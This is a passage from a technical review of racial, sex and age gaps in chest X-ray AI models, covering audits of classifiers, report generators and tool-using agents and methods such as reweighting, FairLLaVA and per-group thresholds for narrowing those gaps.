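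The clearest example comes from Boston patients under 40. Median sensitivity was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients, but Hispanic patients also had fewer false alarms, with a median rate of 13% compared with 28%. By the calculation above, the scores of sick and healthy patients are 1.1 standard deviations apart in both groups, and Hispanic patients' scores are about half a standard deviation lower. This estimate is rough because it combines medians over many classifiers, but the pattern is very close to a pure shift in scores. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in CheXzero.

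Sample size partly explains the contrast between the two measures. A false positive rate is based on the many images that lack the finding, while an AUROC also needs enough images that show it. The results are good evidence that scores shift between racial groups, but the AUROC tests had too little power to establish that the models rank images equally well in every group.

Pooling test patients from all the hospitals gives a different result, with 40 of the 117 classifiers showing a significant racial gap in AUROC. One pneumothorax classifier wrongly flagged 34% of Asian patients' X-rays and 11% of Hispanic patients'. Because these two groups come mostly from different hospitals, the difference may have little to do with race.

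The results for sex were similar to those for race. The false positive rate differed significantly between women and men in 93 classifiers in Boston and 55 at Stanford, but AUROC differed in none. In the Spanish PadChest data, however, AUROC differed in 8 of 54 classifiers. Seven of the eight detected an enlarged heart, and they ranked women's images more accurately. For age, AUROC often differed too, so moving thresholds could remove only part of the gap.

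Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether the shift comes from the encoder's pretraining. They trained new encoders, some on 5,576 X-rays from each of five racial categories, and built 299 more classifiers.

| Encoder | Classifiers with a significant racial gap in false positive rate | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on the natural mix of patients | 146 of 156 | 8.9 points |
| Pretrained on a race-balanced mix | 75 of 78 | 9.6 points |
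| Random weights, no pretraining | 13 of 13 | 9.3 points |

These gaps are averages over the two hospitals. Even an encoder that had learned nothing from images produced the usual gap, so pretraining is probably not the main cause. The experiment is weaker evidence about training data in general, because every encoder fed a final classifier trained on the same labelled X-rays, which the researchers did not balance by race.

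### Models that write text

All of these classifiers produce a score. A report generator either writes "small effusion" or does not, so an auditor sees only one sensitivity and one false positive rate per group and cannot calculate an AUROC from the reports. The estimate from two error rates can still help. If both sensitivity and the false positive rate are lower for women, the model probably just mentions effusions less readily for them. If only sensitivity is lower, the model reads their images less accurately. For yes-or-no questions, an auditor with access to the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" can use them to rank the images and calculate an AUROC. Nobody has yet shown that the pattern in the 117 classifiers also holds for written reports.

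A model that writes text may also make little use of the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about Boston X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label and 13.6% when it had the same label. Three other vision-language models did respond to the label, but still kept about half of the answers that the swap had made wrong.

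For one of those three, Gemma-4, the swap results varied with age. Swapping in an X-ray with the opposite label changed 61% of its correct answers for patients under 50 and 48% for those aged 70 or over. Its answers for older patients also changed less when the new X-ray had the same label, so they may have been more stable in general. Blacking out the region that showed the finding changed 37% of its correct answers for women and 25% for men. On Stanford images, the swap test found no significant difference by age or sex for any model. This is weak evidence that models use the image more for some groups than others, and the study did not compare racial groups. But the swap test is easy to run, and an auditor who finds a gap in a text-writing model should run it separately for each group.

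### Five possible causes

Knowing that scores are shifted does not explain what shifted them. The table lists the main candidates.

| Possible cause | How it can produce a gap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Disease prevalence | The model learns to give lower scores to patients who resemble a healthier group | Compare groups with the same mix of diseases, and models trained on data with different mixes |
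| Age mix | One group is younger, and the model handles young patients differently | Compare groups within age bands |
| View and equipment | Staff use portable machines more often for one group | Compare groups within each view and type of machine |
| Label quality | The reference labels are wrong more often for one group | Have radiologists relabel a sample from every group |
| Demographic shortcut | The model uses signs of race, sex or age as a substitute for signs of disease | Make the model encode the attribute more or less strongly and see whether the gap changes |

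Several of these causes can operate at once. For example, a model might use signs of youth as a shortcut because young patients in its training data were seldom ill.

### Disease prevalence and age

A difference in prevalence between groups cannot directly change sensitivity or the false positive rate, but it can affect them through what the model learned or through the kind of patients in each group. For example, a group in which disease is more common may also have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

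In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects. They trained one standard image network on the Stanford data and another on the Boston data, and set thresholds that gave a 20% false positive rate over all patients. For Black patients, the false positive rate for "no finding" was 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston, so the models wrongly cleared a larger share of them than of patients overall. Their false positive rate for pleural effusion was 16% at Stanford and 15% in Boston.

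The researchers then tested each model on the other hospital's patients and found largely the same shifts. They suggest that the cause may be the make-up of the test sets rather than model bias. However, both models learned from American hospital data labeled by the same software, so they could share a bias, which weakens this evidence.

In a more informative second experiment, they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in age and disease prevalence. The false positive rates for "no finding" moved close to 20% in every group, and at Stanford the gap seemed to disappear. Changing only the share of patients labelled "no finding" could not have closed the gap, so it must have closed because the resampled groups contained different kinds of patients. Black patients at Stanford were five to eight years younger on average than the others. A younger patient with one faint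 abnormality is easier to mistake for a healthy person than an older patient with a large effusion.

Resampling the test patients did not eliminate the gap for pleural effusion. The models still had lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms for Black patients at both hospitals, and a lower AUROC for them at Stanford. The lower AUROC suggests that the models at Stanford really were worse at ranking Black patients by their likelihood of effusion, a problem that the later tests on 117 classifiers may have been too imprecise to detect. The rest of the gap could come from prevalence that the models learned in training, which resampling the test patients does not change.

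A rough calculation supports this. In Boston, 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients' showed an effusion; at Stanford, the figures were 41% and 33%. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, the published AUROCs and a 20% false positive rate for White patients. A model that identified race perfectly and adjusted its scores fully for these frequencies would then have a false positive rate for Black patients of about 11% in Boston and just under 15% at Stanford. The observed drops were smaller, so learned prevalence is easily large enough to explain them, though this does not prove it is the cause.

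Age differences can also create gaps between groups defined by other traits, such as insurance. In the 2026 comparison, patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of people with Medicare, 28% of those with Medicaid and 32% of those with private insurance. Within hospitals, the insurance gap in false positive rate was significant in 116 of 117 classifiers. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band, it remained significant in only 18. The smaller groups made the test less sensitive, but the median gap also came much closer to the level expected by chance, going from 8.9 points, with 2.0 expected, to 6.3 points, with 5.4 expected. Age therefore probably explains most of the apparent effect of insurance.

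### View and equipment

Suppose a model raises false alarms on 30% of portable X-rays and 10% of standard ones, whatever the patient's race. If 70% of group A's X-rays are portable and 40% of group B's are, the false positive rate is 24% for group A and 18% for group B. This 6-point gap is about the same as the median racial gap at Stanford, even though both groups have the same rate within each type of X-ray.

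Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way staff take an X-ray affects how well a model recognises race. Using a separate threshold for each X-ray view reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups. The thresholds did not depend on race, so differences in view must have contributed to the gap.

View and age do not fully explain the racial gap in false positive rate. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant gap in 114 of 117 classifiers when they compared racial groups within the same hospital, and in 88 when they also matched view and age band. The drop could come from smaller groups as well as from a smaller gap. They did not control for the machine or the severity of disease, and either could differ by race within a single view.

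### Wrong labels

The explanations so far depend on the labels being right. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) questioned this in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, a response to the 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. They note that the CheXpert labeller had an F1 of only 0.76 for "no finding", the label the 2021 study used to measure underdiagnosis.

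Their main argument is about the random split of each dataset into training and test images, which puts the same kind of wrong label in both sets. A model that copies the radiologists' misses can then look fair, as in the earlier example of pleural effusions. An auditor can avoid this problem by assuming that the test labels are right. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would have to be right too, and the model would have had no underdiagnosis to copy.

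The argument is sound, but it rules out only one cause of bias. Even with perfect labels, a model could miss more disease in one group because it was trained on too few examples from that group or because its scores for that group are shifted. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the design could not distinguish a biased model from biased data. They do not claim that the 2021 models were fair.

New thresholds or reweighted training data can help narrow a gap caused by differences in age or disease prevalence, because the correct label for a given image is the same in every group. If radiologists label the same pattern as disease in one group and as normal in another, Bernhardt and colleagues see relabelling as the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one. Hospitals that have radiologists reread a sample of images should choose it at random, because rereading only the images where the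 model and the label disagree would miss those where both are wrong.

### Demographic shortcuts

Predicting race from a model's frozen features, as in the CheXzero audit, does not show that the model uses race. Glocker and colleagues showed this by running the same kind of test on four networks.

| Network | AUROC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 |
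| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.67 |

A network that had not been trained on X-rays did as well on this test as one trained to detect disease. The image contains information about race, and almost any rich set of features preserves enough of it for a new layer to predict race. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses race to detect disease, although a low score would be reassuring.

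Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. If the disease predictions depended heavily on race, the features that separate racial groups should also separate sick from healthy patients, but mostly they did not. Sex, disease and race varied along different main directions, and disease detection was about as accurate as before. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they warn that their method could miss weak links. The effusion scores of Black patients were still slightly shifted.

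A more direct test is to train several versions of the model, some to encode age more strongly and others to discard it. The auditor then checks whether the gap widens as the encoding gets stronger. Brown and co-workers developed a method of this kind.

### Whether the cause matters to the patient

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also responded to the 2021 study. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, they argued that researchers must account for such factors before attributing a difference to a patient's group. Bernhardt and colleagues gave an example from the Stanford data. Among women over 40, 7% of White and 9% of Black patients had a "no finding" label, compared with 15% and 21% among women under 40. Bernhardt's team expects a single threshold to perform unequally across groups that differ this much.

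Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences for the patient may be just as bad whatever the cause of the gap. A person whom the software wrongly clears may get no treatment, whether or not the error came from a portable machine. In the invented example above, group A still has more false alarms overall, even though the gap disappears within each view.

I think this reply holds for deciding whether to use a model, but not for deciding how to repair it. It also fails when the labels are wrong, because the model may not be making the extra errors. An audit should therefore publish both the raw gap, which is what patients experience, and the gap within each age band and view. If it publishes only the adjusted gap, a hospital could conclude that a model is safe for a group it serves badly.

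### Systems that call several tools

Finding the cause of a gap is harder when several models contribute to one answer. In an agent, a language model, here called the driver, plans the work and calls other programs. In MedRAX, an agent for chest X-rays, the driver reads a question, chooses a tool such as a classifier or a report generator, reads the result, and either calls another tool or answers.

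In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) audited MedRAX with five drivers. They measured the overall gap in accuracy and then looked for differences at three stages.

| Stage | Comparison between patient groups |
|---|---|
| Individual tools | Accuracy on the questions for which the agent called a given tool |
| Order of tools | How often one tool follows another |
| Final reasoning | A language-model judge's rating of the answer, and the number of hedging words and demographic terms in it |

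One of the two test sets has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 400 Boston X-ray studies, balanced by sex and age. The sex gap in accuracy was about 2 percentage points for four of the five models used to drive the agent. With Qwen3-VL, for example, the agent answered 54.75% of questions correctly, and the gap was 2.17 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 6.29.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all the drivers show some unfairness, but chance alone would produce a gap of this size. With 1,000 questions per sex and an accuracy near 50%, the expected chance gap is 1.8 points. It is probably larger here because each study supplied five questions. If the agent always got all five of a study's questions right or all five wrong, the test would amount to 200 independent cases per sex, and the expected chance gap would be 4 points. The intervals exclude zero only because the gap cannot be negative.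 The audit does not show that the agent is fair either, since it could reliably detect only sex gaps of about 6 points or more.

The paper also reports a gap of up to 20.79 points in equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates for each possible answer. That gap is for age on the other test set, and its interval runs from 8.91 to 33.72. The paper defines an answer by its position in a list of six options, so the measure would compare, for example, how often the agent picks the third option for each group when that option is correct. These positions have no medical meaning, and dividing the questions among them leaves fewer in each comparison.

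The results by stage are better for suggesting causes of a gap than for establishing them. The accuracy gap reached 50 points on questions where the agent used the segmentation tool, which outlines parts of the image. If the agent had used the tool for only four women and four men, two extra correct answers in one group would produce that gap. The driver also controls when the tool is used. If it calls the tool for harder questions about women than about men, accuracy will differ even if the tool works equally well for both.

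The order in which the agent used its tools differed more by sex than by age. On the Boston questions, the agent returned to the classifier after using the visualiser more often when the patient was a man. This might reflect bias in planning, or the men's X-rays might have needed more checking.

Qwen3-VL's final answers had by far the largest hedging gap between the sexes, a difference of about eight words such as "may" or "possibly" per answer on the Boston questions. The interval runs from 0.4 to 35 words, which suggests that a few very long answers account for much of the gap. The 0.21-point difference between women and men in the judge's ratings of Gemini 3 Flash's answers is harder to attribute to chance, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.32. This gap was published without a sign, so readers cannot tell which sex got the worse answers, and the judge may itself rate equally good answers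 differently.

An auditor could separate these explanations by running every question with and without the segmentation tool and comparing how much accuracy changes for women and for men. Forcing the same order of tools on every case would isolate the effect of the driver's planning.

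## Retraining a model to narrow the gap

If a gap comes from what a model learned, its developers can try to close it by retraining the model. The simplest approach is to change how much each group of patients counts in training.

### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling repeats cases from small groups and leaves out some from large ones until the groups are the same size. Reweighting keeps every case but multiplies each one's training error by a weight, which is larger for smaller groups. Both methods rest on the assumption that a model does badly for a group because the training data included too few of that group's patients.

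*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) seems to have narrowed the gap between women and men by training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives more weight to the groups with the largest training error. The study divided patients into eight groups by sex and diagnosis. Compared with a standard loss for uneven data, group DRO raised average F1 from 0.758 to 0.822 for women and from 0.795 to 0.809 for men, so the gap shrank from 0.037 to 0.013. In the rarest group, women with squamous cell cancer, F1 rose from 0.462 to 0.636.

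In report generation, larger groups often don't get higher-scoring reports. White patients are the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR, but Black patients' reports usually score higher, so balancing the data by race gives less weight in training to a group whose reports already score lower. When Bhosale and colleagues used resampling, the racial gap in GREEN scores was 15.3 points, compared with 8.0 for LLaVA-Rad. With reweighting, the gap was 5.5 points, but the overall score was about a third lower than LLaVA-Rad's.

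The size of the weights may explain part of that loss. The test set has 1,381 cases from White patients and 51 from Hispanic patients. If the training data have the same mix, reweighting by race makes one Hispanic patient's report count as much as 27 White patients' reports, so any odd wording in it has an outsized influence.

Resampling helped on one measure, RadGraph F1, where the age gap was 7.5 points compared with 20.0 for LLaVA-Rad, although the overall score was also lower (25.6 compared with 29.8). On PadChest, where patients over 65 are the largest group but never score highest, both methods had a slightly wider age gap in GREEN than LLaVA-Rad. The sex gap also remained when Chen and colleagues oversampled men, though their data were already nearly balanced.

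Results for classifiers are similarly mixed. On the NIH images, *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies, including balanced sampling, and found no significant difference in how much AUROC varied between groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested resampling and group DRO on several datasets, including CheXpert. Some ways of dividing the patients improved fairness, while others lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group and widened the gap.

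Developers can also add synthetic images for rare groups instead of repeating real ones. *FairGen* (2026) reports an 80.0% fairness gain for chest X-ray models trained on such images. That figure combines several fairness measures and comes from tasks other than report writing.

### Learning only from the hardest cases

A model normally learns from every case in a batch, the small set of examples it processes together. Chen and colleagues instead calculate two losses for each case, add them, and train the model only on the cases with the highest totals.

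The first loss measures how badly the model predicts each word of the reference report:

$$L_{\text{word}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid \text{input}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gives it. This loss doesn't distinguish medical terms from ordinary words, so the researchers added a second one. Existing models such as R2Gen first write several candidate reports for each case, and the researchers sort these from best to worst by their ROUGE and CheXpert scores. The model in training should then rate better candidates as more probable:

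$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \max(0,\ \Delta_i - s_i + s_{i+1})$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is the model's score for the $i$-th best of $n$ candidates, and $\Delta_i$ is the margin by which that score should exceed the next candidate's. Suppose the model scores three candidates, from best to worst, at −0.9, −1.2 and −1.0, and the margin is 0.1. The best candidate's score is 0.3 higher than the second's, so that pair adds nothing. The second's score is 0.2 lower than the third's when it should be at least 0.1 higher, so that pair adds 0.3.

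The table shows an invented batch of four, from which the model learns from two.

| Case | Word loss | Ranking loss | Sum | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | No |

With the word loss alone, the model would have learned from case 4 instead of case 3, whose candidates it ranked badly.

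Chen and colleagues say the method gives more emphasis to underserved groups, but the selection rule as written does not use race, sex or age, so a hospital without demographic records could apply it. But a group benefits only if its cases are hard for the model. A case can also be hard because the reference report is wrong or refers to an earlier scan that the model never sees, and training on more of those cases would not help any group.

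Across report generation and summarisation, the method cut the average difference between groups by 35.27%, while text accuracy typically changed by no more than 2%. The 35.27% comes from the researchers' own fairness formula, which, as written, also gives a better score when quality is more uniform within each group. Concentrating on the hardest cases could easily make quality more uniform in this way, so the figure may overstate how much the group averages converged.

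Some other results don't depend on that formula. In report generation, ROUGE, CheXpert precision and F1 rose for men, older patients and White patients. These groups had lower ROUGE scores before, so the ROUGE gap probably narrowed because their reports improved. Older and White patients already had mostly higher CheXpert scores, so a gain for them would widen the gap unless younger and Black patients gained more.

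Most differences between intersectional groups also stopped being significant. But these groups had the largest original disparities, and some of those disparities would shrink by chance in any retrained model.

### How well hard cases match patient groups

Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, tested a related idea with and without demographic labels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from a reward, here 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Their seven datasets include CheXpert, but the model gives diagnoses, not full reports. EQPO divides the learning signal from each group by

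$$T = \sqrt{N} \times \bar{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases in the group and $\bar{r}$ is their average reward. A second factor of the same form applies to the whole dataset. Small groups and groups with many wrong answers therefore count for more. If one group has 100 cases, another has 10,000 and both have the same average reward, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 1% to 9%.

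When labels are missing, EQPO clusters cases by their pattern of rewards. The clusters matched the recorded groups only weakly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.109, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the largest gap in F1 between groups for two base models, averaged over the datasets.

| Training method | QoQ-Med3-8B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.092 | 0.080 |
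| With resampling | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| With group DRO | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| EQPO without labels | 0.072 | 0.107 |
| EQPO with labels | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Without demographic labels, EQPO raised MedGemma's overall F1 from 0.312 to 0.351, but it narrowed the gap in one model and widened it in the other. Difficulty is therefore an unreliable substitute for knowing a patient's group. Even with labels, MedGemma's gap shrank by only 9%. On CheXpert, the model's F1 rose by 24.4% for women and 34.4% for men, so the method may not have narrowed the sex gap on that dataset.

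### How FairLLaVA hides age, sex and race

Bhosale and colleagues' FairLLaVA uses demographic labels during training but not afterwards. As the report generator processes an X-ray, it produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers it uses to predict the report's words. A small classifier uses the hidden state to predict the patient's age group, sex and race. The report generator learns to make the classifier fail while still predicting the radiologist's words.

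The word loss is the same as in Chen and colleagues' method. The classifier has its own loss:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\operatorname{average}_{i}\ \log q(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the true group of patient $i$, $h_i$ is that patient's hidden state, and $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true group. The third loss measures how much the hidden state reveals, by comparing each patient's own hidden state with those of other patients:

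$$L_{\text{info}} = \operatorname{average}_{i}\ \log q(a_i \mid h_i) - \operatorname{average}_{i \neq j}\ \log q(a_i \mid h_j)$$

Suppose half the patients are women and the classifier gives everyone's true sex a probability of 0.9. For a woman, it gives "female" a probability of 0.9 based on her own hidden state, and 0.9 or 0.1 about equally often based on other patients' hidden states, so $L_{\text{info}}$ is about 1.1. If the hidden states contain no information about sex, every probability is 0.5 and the loss is zero.

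The total adds the three losses with adjustable weights:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{info}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{word}}$$

Training on each batch has two steps. The first trains the classifier while the report generator stays fixed. The second keeps the classifier fixed and trains the report generator to lower the other two losses, changing only some small added components and the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. Each attribute has its own classifier. In the main MIMIC-CXR run, the weights were 0.6 for age, 0.2 for race and 0.1 for sex, roughly in line with the original gaps.

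Older adversarial methods train the demographic classifier in advance. Bhosale and colleagues also tested one of these, and its overall GREEN score was 9.4, compared with 35.8 for LLaVA-Rad. They blame the fixed classifier for pushing the model to forget clinical knowledge, but their own experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they used a fixed classifier in FairLLaVA to remove age alone, overall GREEN was 33.1, one point lower than with a classifier trained alongside the model.

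### Raw gaps beside equity-scaled scores

The table compares the methods on MIMIC-CXR in GREEN points, with the equity-scaled score (overall quality divided by 1 plus the gap) alongside.

| Method | Overall | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | Equity-scaled, race | Equity-scaled, age | Equity-scaled, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.82 | 8.02 | 16.91 | 2.29 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 10.88 |
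| Reweighting | 24.38 | 5.50 | 14.93 | 0.04 | 3.75 | 1.53 | 23.42 |
| Resampling | 34.61 | 15.25 | 16.05 | 1.15 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 16.11 |
| Adversarial classifier | 9.36 | 3.00 | 11.32 | 0.31 | 2.34 | 0.76 | 7.15 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.32 | 9.97 | 12.29 | 1.80 | 3.11 | 2.78 | 12.27 |

FairLLaVA had a smaller age gap than LLaVA-Rad but a larger racial gap. Reweighting produced much worse reports overall, but it had by far the best equity-scaled score for sex because its sex gap was close to zero. FairLLaVA's published equity-scaled score for age is 2.78, but calculating it from the other columns gives about 2.58. The published figures are medians over repeated resampling, which could explain the mismatch.

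The racial result reverses when other attributes are held fixed.

| Comparison | Race gap, LLaVA-Rad to FairLLaVA | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN, all patients | 8.02 to 9.97 | 16.91 to 12.29 | 2.29 to 1.80 |
| GREEN, other attributes fixed | 6.30 to 4.78 | 17.28 to 12.89 | 3.54 to 2.74 |
| RadGraph F1, all patients | 6.20 to 3.50 | 19.97 to 5.60 | 2.23 to 0.47 |
| RadGraph F1, other attributes fixed | 3.59 to 3.26 | 10.38 to 7.33 | 1.17 to 1.08 |

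The narrowing of the age gap is the most convincing result, since the gap shrinks by at least 25% in all four rows. The evidence on race is weaker. With age and sex held fixed, the 51 cases from Hispanic patients are spread over six age and sex combinations, an average of fewer than nine in each, so a change from 6.30 to 4.78 could easily be due to chance.

Some of the narrowing probably came from worse reports for the better-served patients, which researchers call levelling down. FairLLaVA's overall GREEN score was 1.5 points below LLaVA-Rad's. Cases from the youngest age group made up only 87 of the 2,000 test cases, so their reports' scores would have had to fall by about 34 points on average to cause that drop alone. Reports must have got worse in at least one of the two older groups.

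On PadChest, retraining did not lower overall quality, but it narrowed the age gap only slightly. The gap in GREEN fell from 31.52 to 30.53 points, still about three quarters of the overall score, which rose slightly from 39.78 to 40.03. The equity-scaled score rose from 1.22 to 1.27.

Runs that changed only the weights give better evidence that the method has an effect. Bhosale and colleagues gave one attribute at a time a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. Each attribute's equity-scaled GREEN and RadGraph F1 scores were best when its own weight was highest. For age, the equity-scaled GREEN score was 3.34 at a weight of 0.6 and about 1.84 at 0.2.

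They also compared FairLLaVA with R2Gen, Chen and colleagues' method, on equity-scaled CheXpert F1. FairLLaVA scored about 69, compared with 24 for R2Gen. The difference is weak evidence about fairness. If F1 and the gap were both on a scale of 0 to 100, an equity-scaled score of 68.7 for age would require a gap below half a point, which is hard to believe given the other age gaps. The gaps are probably expressed as fractions, so the score mostly reflects overall quality, and FairLLaVA is a much larger model than R2Gen.

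### Whether the model loses useful information

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues against the goal of removing demographic information. If a model's internal representations have the same distribution in every group, its predictions must too, even when one group is sicker.

Suppose 40 of 100 older patients and 10 of 100 younger patients have a pleural effusion. If a model must report the same number of effusions in each group and reports 25, it misses at least 15 in the older patients and falsely reports at least 15 in the younger ones. Whatever the number, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30%, the difference in how common effusions are between the groups.

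One method hides demographic information only among patients with the same diagnosis, so disease rates can still differ between groups. Petersen and colleagues argue that this still goes too far, because a single label covers both mild and severe disease. If older patients tend to have larger effusions, the model can match the groups only by representing a small effusion in a young patient like a larger one in an older patient. The model would then handle patients with similar disease differently, which the method was supposed to prevent.

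The objection is particularly strong for written reports. The more findings a report can include, the easier it is to guess a patient's group from the correct findings alone. A mention of a mastectomy, for example, strongly indicates the patient's sex, so no model can write such reports accurately and keep its predictions independent of sex.

FairLLaVA penalises demographic information but doesn't require the model to be completely independent of it. The word loss also rewards accurate reports, so the model can keep details it needs to predict the radiologist's text. The small drop in overall GREEN suggests that the model didn't lose much clinical content on average, but an average can hide the loss of rare findings.

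Bhosale and colleagues looked for such losses by comparing how often findings were positive in the reference and generated reports. Most rates differed little. For pleural effusion in patients over 65, the rate was 76.4% in the reference reports and 82.4% in the generated ones. The largest drop was for support devices in Asian patients, from 77.9% to 70.1%. But the check included only findings with a rate of at least 70% in a group, which a model is least likely to stop reporting.

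The reported rates of collapsed lung (pneumothorax), 73.6% in the youngest patients and 78.4% in Hispanic patients, are also too high to be credible for a hospital's chest X-rays. The count probably includes sentences such as "no pneumothorax". If so, the check shows that the model still mentions these conditions, but not that it reports them in the right patients.

There is also evidence that removing demographic signals from classifiers can do harm. In the comparison of six strategies on NIH images, a standard image network trained with such signals neutralised had the lowest AUROC for its worst-served group. Petersen and colleagues conclude that hiding demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and they recommend measuring performance in each group directly. That seems right for deciding whether to use a model, but it leaves open whether a partial penalty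 is useful in training.

### When correcting one attribute worsens another

Bhosale and colleagues also trained versions of FairLLaVA that target only one attribute. The table shows these versions' gaps in RadGraph F1 and GREEN with the other attributes held fixed.

| Attribute targeted | Race, RadGraph | Age, RadGraph | Sex, RadGraph | Race, GREEN | Age, GREEN | Sex, GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
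| None (LLaVA-Rad) | 3.59 | 10.38 | 1.17 | 6.30 | 17.28 | 3.54 |
| Race | 2.98 | 9.06 | 1.41 | 4.59 | 16.88 | 1.84 |
| Age | 4.12 | 8.17 | 1.61 | 6.37 | 14.88 | 3.03 |
| Sex | 2.89 | 9.29 | 1.18 | 6.01 | 16.04 | 1.81 |
| All three | 3.26 | 7.33 | 1.08 | 4.78 | 12.89 | 2.74 |

Targeting age narrowed the age gap but widened the racial and sex gaps in RadGraph F1. On GREEN, the racial gap hardly changed and the sex gap shrank. The side effects are small and could be due to chance, but they are a good reason to measure every attribute after correcting one. Targeting all three attributes made every gap narrower than LLaVA-Rad's and narrowed the age gap more than targeting age alone did, possibly because race and sex are correlated with age in these data, so hiding all three removes more of the clues to a patient's age.

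### Report generators with broader training goals

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, built BiasCareVL, a model that can write reports. Its training limits the influence of the most common patterns in the data. They compared its performance across patient groups only for classifying 26 chest findings. Its accuracy differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between Asian, Black and White patients and by 5.7 points between age groups. The age gap for three unaided radiologists ranged from 11.8 to 14.4 points.

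A model could miss many more rare diseases in one group than in another and still show accuracy gaps this small. Most of the 26 findings are absent from any given X-ray, and each absent finding that the model leaves out counts as correct, so missed rare diseases have little effect on accuracy. The comparison with radiologists also can't show how much the bias controls contributed, because that would require a comparison with the same model trained without them.

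*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* describes how developers trained UniRG-CXR, rewarding it first for matching the reference report on three measures, including RadGraph F1, and then also for making fewer clinical errors. The reward had no fairness term. Many report generators omit clinically significant findings. Radiologists counted an average of 0.875 such omissions per UniRG-CXR report, compared with 0.975 for GPT-5 and 1.283 for MedGemma. Fewer omissions could help the groups whose findings models most often leave out, but the paper does not break down these averages by sex, age or race.

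## Correcting a gap without retraining and checking that the correction holds

Many hospitals buy a model they cannot retrain, because the developer keeps its parameters private. They may still be able to change its decision threshold, its prompt or the rule it uses to pick each word. These changes take little effort and are easy to undo, but they do not improve how well the model reads images.

### Thresholds for each X-ray view

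Lotter's 2024 study reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by using a separate threshold for each X-ray view. The software needs the view of each image, but not the patient's race.

In the earlier example, group A had more false alarms than group B because more of its X-rays were portable. Suppose that scores for sick and healthy patients are 1.5 standard deviations apart in both portable and standard images, and that sick and healthy patients have the same mix of the two image types. The hospital can then correct the gap by giving each type its own threshold, set to produce 20% false alarms.

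| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, one threshold | 24% | 18% |
| False positive rate, threshold for each type | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, one threshold | 76% | 69% |
| Sensitivity, threshold for each type | 74% | 74% |

Both gaps close, although group A loses a little sensitivity. The result depends on the model ranking both types of image equally well. If portable images are harder to read, the group with more of them will still get worse results.

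In real data, view-specific thresholds would probably leave much of the racial gap in place, because most of the classifiers that Lotfinia and colleagues tested still had a racial gap among patients matched for view and age.

### Thresholds for each patient group

A hospital can also set a threshold for each group directly. This can equalise both false-positive and false-negative rates across groups only if the model ranks cases equally well within each group.

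Suppose each group has 100 patients with a finding and 900 without. Scores for patients without the finding average 0 in both groups, while scores for patients with it average 1.5 in group 1 and 1.0 in group 2. The standard deviation is 1 in every case.

| Thresholds for groups 1 and 2 | Sensitivity, group 1 | Sensitivity, group 2 | False positive rate, group 1 | False positive rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
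| 1.0 and 1.0 | 69% | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 69% | 69% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 77% | 69% | 23% | 31% |

Lowering group 2's threshold to 0.5 finds 19 more sick patients but produces 135 more false alarms, about seven for each additional patient found. The third row spreads the difference over both kinds of error, so the largest gap is 8 points, compared with 19 in the first row and 15 in the second.

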